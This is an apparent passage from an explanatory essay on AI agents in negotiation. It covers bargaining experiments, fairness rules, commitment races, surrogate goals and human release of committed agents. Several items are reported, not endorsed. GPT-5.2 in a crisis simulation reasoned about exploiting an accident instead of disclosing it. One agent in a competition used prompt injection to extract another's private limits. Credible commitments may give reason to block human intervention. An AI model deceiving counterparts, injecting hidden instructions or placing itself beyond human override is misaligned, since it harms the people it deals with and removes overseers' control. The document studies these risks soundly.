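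Some negotiators received a ranked list of the other side's priorities, which should help them see which points the other side will refuse to give up and which it would trade for little in return. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each condition and scored the results from 0, for a deal no better than walking away, to 1, for a negotiator's ideal deal.

| Who had the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
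|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller's drop is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that having the list helped the seller.

The models' written reasoning shows that they understood the list. Informed negotiators identified the other side's main priorities early and mostly correctly. The sellers then moved toward what the buyer wanted without asking for anything in return. When the two sides preferred different versions of a feature such as the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63–91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't.

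Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by making each negotiator state, before every offer, what it would give and what it wanted in exchange. The individual offers looked more sensible, but the final deals were no more efficient. Among informed negotiators, the share of talks that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%.

The final price depended far more on the first price anyone proposed than on how much either side cared about price. A negotiator who opened with an extreme demand might therefore do well against these models whether or not it was committed to it.

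### How many refusals a good deal takes

Liang and Xu compared models with a theoretical benchmark in a supply-chain negotiation. The buyer knows the demand for a product, but the seller doesn't. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment until one accepts, and each round of delay makes the deal worth less. The benchmark is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side plays the best strategy available given its beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies.

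Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba took part in 9,840 negotiations and reached agreement in 98.9% of them. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark. The delay destroyed 21–34% of the best possible joint profit, depending on how patient the two sides were.

Some of the extra refusals were useful. The most capable models took 3.25 rounds and, leaving delay aside, achieved 98.9% of the best possible joint profit. The least capable took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0%. Liang and Xu think the stronger models were using rejected proposals to search for a better contract. They treat the penalty for delay as a stress test, since computers can exchange offers so fast that an extra round may barely reduce profit.

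The weakest models refused too little. In 19.2% of their negotiations they accepted a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. Like GPT-4o-mini's record, this suggests that weak models sometimes refuse too little and sometimes too much.

Patience had the largest effect on how the two sides divided the profit, accounting for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu's design could explain. Bargaining theory also predicts that patient negotiators get more, but an AI agent's owner can choose how patiently it bargains. An owner who needs a quick deal can instruct the agent to bargain as if it had plenty of time, which is a modern version of Schelling's idea of sending a negotiator with instructions not to yield.

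In the experiment, both agents had read how patient each side was. A real opponent usually can't see the agent's instructions, so it has to infer the agent's patience from its refusals, knowing that every owner has a reason to choose the patient setting. The instruction to be patient is therefore likely to work less well outside the laboratory, unless the owner can prove what the agent's instructions say.

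The split of profit also depended on which company made the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen.

### Comparisons with people

Direct comparisons with human negotiators give mixed results. Liang and Xu cite work by Kirshner and colleagues (2026), who found AI agents more intent on reaching agreement than people. This increased the total gain but may have made the split less equal. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found models significantly more aggressive than human national security experts. Payne reports that the models' choices also depended heavily on how the researchers described the scenario. Models may therefore be more accommodating than people in a sale but less accommodating in a military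 confrontation.

The ultimatum game allows a simpler comparison, because the responder can only accept or refuse. NegotiationArena, a 2024 platform, has models play it along with trading games and price negotiations. According to Cosentino and colleagues, its creators showed that tactics such as aggression can change the final payoffs.

Even if a model rejected low offers in the ultimatum game about as often as people do, the match would be hard to interpret. People often reject low offers out of anger, but a model may have learned from descriptions of the game that people reject them. It would then be imitating the human result, and small changes in the rules or wording might stop it from refusing.

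### Agents acting for real people

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested agents by having them trade books for people who would keep what the agents got. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. An agent running on Claude then traded on each person's behalf with other people's agents. Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check how well the agent understood their taste.

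The agents ranked pairs of books in the same order as their person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat. But in about four pairs in ten, an agent choosing between the two books would have turned down the one its person preferred. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their people, and less because they traded badly.

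According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Financial Times, agents negotiating over books did slightly better when told to be tough and unsparing. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books lower on their list so that everyone would get one. Their owners might have approved, but an agent that did the same when negotiating a salary or rent would give away a lot of its owner's money.

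Anthropic also reran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and found that the model mattered more than the instructions. The model also appeared to matter in *Project Deal*, an earlier Anthropic experiment in which some agents ran on the Claude model Opus and others on Haiku. Liang and Xu report that the more capable agents sold for more and bought for less.

This may not contradict the large effect of patience in the supply-chain study, where the owner set the agent's patience through its instructions. Those instructions changed how much the agent lost by waiting, and the other side knew about them. A general order to be tough changes neither that loss nor the agent's alternatives, so it may do less to make a refusal credible.

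Opponents can also attack an agent's ability to refuse. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran a competition with more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents. 凤凰网 reports that one agent tried to get private information from another by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message in the hope that the other agent will obey them. If an agent reveals the least it would accept, it loses most of the benefit of holding out for more.

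### What these experiments leave untested

None of these experiments tested whether a model can tell a committed refusal from a mistaken one. The simulated opponents in TERMS-Bench refuse because of their limit, urgency or stance, never because they misread an offer or made a promise to someone else. When two models negotiate, researchers can read the reasons each wrote down, but they have no independent record of the true cause.

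When an accident in Payne's study made a model's action more severe, the model could have said so in its public statement. In several of the examples Payne quotes, the model instead reasoned about how to exploit the confusion. After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent "may now believe I am willing to escalate unpredictably". The opponent saw only the action, so its failure to recognize an accident shows little about its judgment.

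There is also one example of the reverse error. In a game it lost badly, GPT-5.2 saw that Claude kept doing more than it had announced and put this down to "poor self-calibration". Payne thinks Claude was doing it on purpose. If so, GPT-5.2 mistook a deliberate policy for incompetence.

The experiments also don't show whether models acting as advisors are too quick to recommend conceding. In all of them, the model was a party to the dispute or acted for one. The car sellers made concessions without getting anything in return, while the leaders in the nuclear crisis made none, so a model's conduct in one setting is a poor basis for predicting its advice in another.

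A researcher could test a model with the example of the firm facing baseless claims, asking whether the firm should settle for 10 or fight for 30 and changing only the number of later claimants who will hear the result. If a fight has a 50% chance of deterring each later claimant and the firm settles with the rest, fighting costs more on average than settling when there are three later claimants and less when there are five. A model concedes too readily if it recommends settling in both cases, and is too stubborn if it recommends fighting when there are no later claimants.

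## How an AI negotiator or advisor should respond

How an AI system should respond to a refusal depends on whether it is advising the person who refuses, negotiating against them, or mediating between the two sides.

A small supplier and a large buyer are negotiating a two-year renewal of their parts contract. At the present price, the supplier would earn 30 from the contract and the buyer would save 10 compared with its next-best source. The buyer demands a price cut worth 10, which would leave each with 20, and says it will otherwise buy elsewhere. The supplier refuses, although the cut would cost it only 10 and losing the contract would cost it 30.

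### Advising the supplier

The advisor should start by asking what the supplier's owner is protecting by refusing. She thinks there is a 50% chance that three other customers will hear about this cut and each want one worth 4. She also sees a 50% chance that the buyer will return halfway through the contract and demand a further cut worth 8. Conceding is therefore worth 20 − 6 − 4 = 10 on average.

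Refusing is worth 30 if the buyer stays and nothing if it leaves. If the owner thinks the buyer is 50% likely to leave, refusing is worth 15 and is the better choice. The advisor should show her how much this result depends on her guesses.

| What the owner expects after conceding | Average value of conceding | Refusing pays if the chance of losing the buyer is below |
|---|---|---|
| No further demands | 20 | 33% |
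| Perhaps another cut for the buyer | 16 | 47% |
| Perhaps cuts for the other customers | 14 | 53% |
| Perhaps both | 10 | 67% |

These figures apply when the supplier can survive without the buyer. If it can't, and its other customers bring in 20, losing the buyer would also cost it that 20. The limit in the last row would then drop from 67% to 40%.

The advisor should also correct mistakes. For example, if the owner is holding out because she has spent 25 on a machine that makes only this buyer's parts, the advisor should point out that this is sunk-cost reasoning.

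The owner may refuse for a reason that doesn't belong in the calculation, such as that the cut would have to come out of her workers' wages. The advisor shouldn't treat this reason as a bias or make up a number for it. It can tell her that if the buyer is 80% likely to leave, refusing is worth 6 and conceding 10, so protecting the wages costs her 4 on average. If she thinks the wages are worth that, the advisor should help her refuse effectively, for instance by suggesting terms that would save the buyer money without cutting wages.

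An AI advisor should be cautious about taking over a negotiation, because the client may be the only one who knows what a good result would be. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than 200 people preferred an AI advisor that left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them. The paper also cites evidence that language models tend to concede on trades where a person would hold out, so an advisor that finds a client stubborn should check its own figures too.

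### Negotiating for the buyer

The buyer's agent doesn't know the owner's reasons. It can raise the pressure, add an assurance, offer the same cut in a different form or walk away.

The agent could put pressure on the owner by openly inviting bids from rival suppliers. If she believes the buyer is 70% likely to leave, refusing is worth only 9 to her, and she concedes. But an owner who is protecting wages may still refuse. If the buyer then leaves 70% of the time, its average gain is 3, compared with 20 if the owner concedes and 10 if it pays the old price. Pressure is therefore worthwhile only if the owner is more than 41% likely to concede.

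A written guarantee against further cuts removes one of the owner's worries and raises the value of conceding from 10 to 14, still slightly less than the 15 she expects from refusing. A strong buyer's promise is hard to believe on its own, so the guarantee should include a penalty for breaking it.

The buyer could help the supplier save face by asking for the same money as a discount on orders larger than any other customer places. The supplier can then truthfully tell its other customers that its ordinary price hasn't changed. Conceding is now worth 16, or 20 with the guarantee as well, and the owner accepts. This works because it preserves what she was protecting. If the agent expected the other customers to find out and demand the same, it would be misleading her by proposing this.

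Walking away costs the buyer the 10 it would have saved by buying at the old price. It makes sense if no price suits both sides, or if paying the old price would encourage the buyer's other suppliers to refuse price cuts worth more than 10 in total.

The agent should usually try the new form and the guarantee before adding pressure. They cost little, and the owner's response helps show why she refused. The agent should offer them together in exchange for the cut, because adding one improvement after each refusal will teach her to keep refusing.

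### Mediating between them

A mediator can hear things that neither side would tell the other. The owner won't tell the buyer that she fears how her other customers would react, because the buyer could threaten to tell them. Yang and Nyarko tested an AI system as an "information fiduciary", a third party that both sides can confide in and that must not use what it learns against either of them.

In a January 2026 experiment, 344 people in the United States negotiated in pairs over a fictional web domain, which a geography teacher had bought by mistake and a small business owner wanted. In the control group, each pair's agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, then interviewed each person privately and drafted a revised deal. The new deal replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

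Both people accepted the model's proposal in 65 of 75 pairs. The model left the price unchanged in 73 of the proposals and mostly added terms on matters like payment dates and the transfer of the domain. Only 16% of these pairs had included any terms besides the price in their own deals. People in this group rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and thought their deals were fairer. Some of the difference may come from the attention they got in the interview, which the control group didn't have. Nobody had to carry out the new terms, so the experiment can't show how much they were worth.

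The timing of the interview matters because a buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, when the seller could hold out for more, but can safely reveal it once they have agreed on a price. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which, before the auction, 42% of bidders recommended the option they knew the buyer wanted. Afterward, 94% of winning bidders did so.

These results may not extend to a refusal, because every pair already had a deal to fall back on, while the supplier and the buyer are still arguing about the price. A mediator could try to give them a fallback by persuading them to extend the old contract for three months, but the buyer would have to give up its deadline. Without an extension, both sides have a reason to exaggerate to the mediator, just as they do to each other.

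The mediator can still ask each side why it holds its position. If the owner mentions her other customers, the mediator can suggest a discount for large orders without explaining where the idea came from. It shouldn't tell the buyer whether the owner is bluffing. That would help the buyer in this negotiation, but nobody would confide in the mediator afterward.

### Whether firmness deserves respect

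Suppose the buyer has 100 suppliers like this one. Thirty are committed to refusing any cut, and the other 70 would give in to a buyer that was certain to leave otherwise. If the buyer's agent yields to every refusal, all 100 suppliers will learn to refuse, and the buyer saves 1,000. If the agent never yields, the buyer saves 1,400 from the 70 and nothing from the 30. The buyer is 400 better off than if its agent always yielded, but the suppliers lose 1,600 between them, mostly from the broken contracts.

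An AI agent that yields to every show of firmness rewards bluffing and extortion, but one that ignores firmness loses deals that both sides wanted. The buyer's best policy depends on how many suppliers are committed. If 70 were committed instead of 30, never yielding would bring in only 600.

One proposal is to respect commitments to refuse exploitation and resist commitments to exploit others. This rule is clear for a firm facing baseless claims or a victim of ransomware. It is less helpful to the supplier, which would still get 20 after the cut and would have had nothing from this buyer if the buyer had stayed away. The buyer's demand is therefore hard bargaining, and refusing it isn't a defense against exploitation.

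If the supplier spent 25 on the machine, the contract leaves the supplier 5 ahead at the old price and 5 behind after the cut, so the same demand would now count as exploitation. But if the comparison starts today, after the machine has been bought, the supplier is still better off accepting the cut than losing the buyer. Whether the demand is exploitation depends on the baseline, and each side will choose the one that suits it.

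The proposed line also permits a lot of greed. The supplier could commit to a price that leaves the buyer only 1, and the buyer would still be better off than if the supplier had stayed away.

The distinction is more useful for deciding what an agent may do than for judging the other side. An agent knows what it is demanding and why, so it can follow a rule never to commit itself to a demand that would leave the other party worse off than if that party had never dealt with the agent. It knows much less about the other party's history and alternatives.

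### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

An agent can also discourage unfair demands without refusing all of them. *Ultimatum game*, a page on the Alignment Forum, describes a rule that Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested for dividing 10 when the responder considers an even split fair:

1. Accept any offer of 5 or more.
2. If the proposer keeps more than 5, accept with a probability just below 5 divided by what the proposer keeps.

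A proposer who asks for 6 therefore succeeds slightly less than 5/6 of the time and earns slightly less than 5 on average. An even split guarantees 5, so a proposer who knows the rule gains nothing by asking for more.

| Proposer keeps | Responder accepts slightly less than | Proposer's average | Responder's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83% | just under 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
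| 7 | 71% | just under 5 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 63% | just under 5 | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| 9 | 56% | just under 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

Refusing every unfair offer would also deter the proposer, but it would leave the responder with nothing whenever somebody made one. Another advantage is that the responder doesn't have to work out whether the proposer is bluffing, mistaken or committed, since the response is the same in each case. *Ultimatum game* makes an exception for things that nobody designed. If a field yields little grain, the farmer should take what there is, because refusing it won't make the field yield more.

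The proposer has to know the probability in advance and believe it. An AI agent might do this by publishing its code and using a random draw that both sides can check. A rejection must also be final. If a proposer who keeps 6 can try again after a rejection, one of the two attempts will succeed 97% of the time, and the proposer earns 5.8 on average.

The rule also works less well when other responders are softer. Suppose most responders accept an offer of 3 with 70% probability, which gives the proposer 4.9 on average, but some accept it 90% of the time. If more than one responder in 14 is this soft, offering 3 to everyone earns the proposer more than offering 5. Current models often concede without getting anything in return, so an agent in a market full of them may have to reject more often than the table suggests.

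The main weakness is that honest people disagree about what is fair. The supplier may think the old price is fair, with 30 for itself and 10 for the buyer, while the buyer may think 20 each is fair. If the buyer offers that split, the supplier accepts with a probability just below 10/20. Slightly more than half the time, the contract ends and both get nothing, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

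Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013) proposed an earlier version of the idea that doesn't use chance. An agent accepts less than it thinks fair only if the other side also ends up with less than its fair share. Suppose one agent thinks a fair deal gives each side 12, while the other thinks it deserves 13 and the first should get 11. Without a deal, each gets 8. The first agent should refuse those terms, but it could accept a deal that gives it 10 and the other agent 11. Both do better than with no deal, and the other agent gains nothing by thinking it deserves more.

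In a reply to that post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side what the other thinks it deserves. The supplier would get 20 and the buyer 10, which wastes 10 of the 40, while Yudkowsky's rule of random acceptance wastes 20 on average. But under Armstrong's rule, a spiteful buyer could hurt the supplier, at no loss to itself, by saying that the supplier deserves less. According to *Ultimatum game*, Armstrong had proved that no bargaining rule can avoid all waste and also remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences. Nobody has derived Yudkowsky's rule from more basic principles.

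### When the AI is the commitment

The supplier's owner could also hand the negotiation to an AI agent with a locked instruction never to lower the price. A buyer who can verify the instruction knows that more pressure won't work. This kind of commitment is most dangerous when it involves nuclear weapons.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked 800 people in Britain to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. Everyone read that Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. Some read that he would make the final decision to launch. Others read that an AI system would launch automatically, and that British and American intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

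Respondents who read about the automated system put the chance of a nuclear launch 12 percentage points higher. They were also more likely to strongly oppose using force (20% compared with 11%). Still, between 42% and 47% of each group supported using force. Schwartz and Horowitz ran two further experiments with less emphatic wording, one on about 1,060 members of the public and one on 117 members of Parliament. They describe the evidence from all three as somewhat inconsistent.

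The confirmation from intelligence agencies made the commitment easier to believe than it would be in a real crisis, where a government could falsely claim to have switched on such a system and the other side would have to guess whether it had.

The Soviet Union built something similar during the Cold War, called Dead Hand. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it would pass launch authority to an officer in a bunker. The officer still had to decide whether to launch, and that human judgment can matter a great deal. In 1983, a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and didn't pass it on.

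*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An AI system that verifiably deletes private information can make people more willing to share it, but the same ability makes threats more effective. For example, a ransomware gang would collect more if its victims could be sure of getting their files back. The paper also points out that some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to prevent human intervention.

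One safeguard is to make commitments that bind only by agreement. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which each agent proposes its own next action and then sees all the proposals. The proposals become binding only if every agent accepts them. Otherwise, each agent acts freely. This helps agents that want to cooperate but don't trust each other, and nobody can use it to impose a threat. It wouldn't help the supplier hold its price, because the buyer would decline.

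### Committing too early

If both sides can use an AI agent to commit themselves, each has a reason to commit first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this could push AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought carefully. Being first here means committing before learning what the other side has committed to, regardless of which side commits earlier in time.

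In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, meaning only to protect themselves. One regards any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a different formula for a fair division. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand unacceptable, and they go to war.

One could object that people rarely end up in such fights, because bullies get a bad reputation. Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could bind itself just by changing its code, and might be able to make threats so devastating that reputation would matter less. He wasn't certain the problem was serious.

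Random acceptance deters unfair demands when the other side knows the agent follows that rule, because making such a demand then gains nothing. It may fail when the other side commits without knowing this. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Anthony DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. When a reader suggested random acceptance as the solution, DiGiovanni answered that the other side may have made its commitment while expecting a different policy. The rule would then come too late to prevent the demand, though it would still limit the damage because the responder sometimes accepts.

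A waiting period would help with some of these cases. If the supplier's and the buyer's agents had to announce their price limits a week before the limits became binding, each would have time to withdraw its limit if the two were incompatible. But each would also have an incentive to wait for the other to withdraw, so the delay might only move the contest to the last hour.

### Making failure less costly

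DiGiovanni's agenda is about preparing for cases where bargaining fails anyway. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with, even if they disagree about what is fair. The basic idea is to make conflict less harmful while each side bargains as if it were as harmful as before.

For instance, two sides could agree that if talks fail, they will simulate the war they would have fought and accept its result, so the likely winner still wins but nobody dies. Similarly, the supplier and the buyer could agree to extend the old contract for three months if their talks fail, while both look for other partners. Suppose this is worth 3 to the supplier and 1 to the buyer. Both would prefer this to an immediate break.

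But the extension makes it safer to hold out. The owner should refuse as long as the chance of losing the buyer is below 67% without the extension, or below 74% with it. The buyer has a similar reason to be more stubborn, and if both hold out more often, they could lose what the extension was meant to save. Each side therefore has to show that its demands are the same as they would have been if the other had rejected the arrangement. People could hardly prove that about themselves, but an AI agent might be able to if the other side can inspect its code and see how it would have acted.

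Another example is a surrogate goal, which Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. An agent with a surrogate goal cares slightly more about a harmless substitute than about the thing a threatener would normally attack. Suppose a company's agent would pay as much to save a worthless file as to save the customer records. An extortionist who believes this can threaten the file instead and expect the same ransom. If the agent refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the company loses only the worthless file. The agent must be no more willing to pay than before, because otherwise the company becomes a better target.

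DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to adopt such arrangements by default, but worries that a hasty commitment or a badly written rule could prevent this. For example, a developer might reasonably forbid an AI system from changing its goals without human approval, which would also stop it from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when no human can answer. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case, but the exception would be risky because a system could misjudge whether it applies.

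### Letting the principal release the agent

The supplier's agent acts for its principal, the owner. If she has locked it into refusing any cut, she needs a way to release it, because the reasons for the commitment can disappear. The buyer may offer a guarantee that removes her worries, a bank may call in a loan, or the agent may have misread the demand. Without a release, the agent would keep refusing, and she would lose 30 defending a rule she no longer wants.

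A commitment she can cancel can still deter, because deterrence rarely needs certainty. The risk is that the buyer will ignore the agent and telephone her. In the example of the baseless claim, the claimant stays away if it thinks the chance of a fight is above 60%. The firm could therefore still deter claimants if it released its agent in fewer than 40% of cases, provided they couldn't bring about the release themselves.

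The owner should therefore decide in advance what would justify a release from the commitment, such as a factual error, a binding guarantee or losses above a set limit. Pressure from the buyer should not count. She could also require her accountant's agreement and a day's delay, so that nobody can talk her into conceding over the phone. The agent should keep her informed of what she is losing by refusing and tell her when one of the conditions might apply.

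A release also has to work in the time available. In 2003, during the Iraq War, an automated American missile defense system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. Hammond and colleagues report that the operators had one minute to override the system and chose to trust it. A day's delay suits a price negotiation, but when there is only a minute to decide and the harm can't be undone, it is safer to design the system to do nothing until a person approves. A 2024 US law calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, and Presidents Xi and Biden reached a similar understanding that year. Schwartz and Horowitz note that Russia has made no such pledge.
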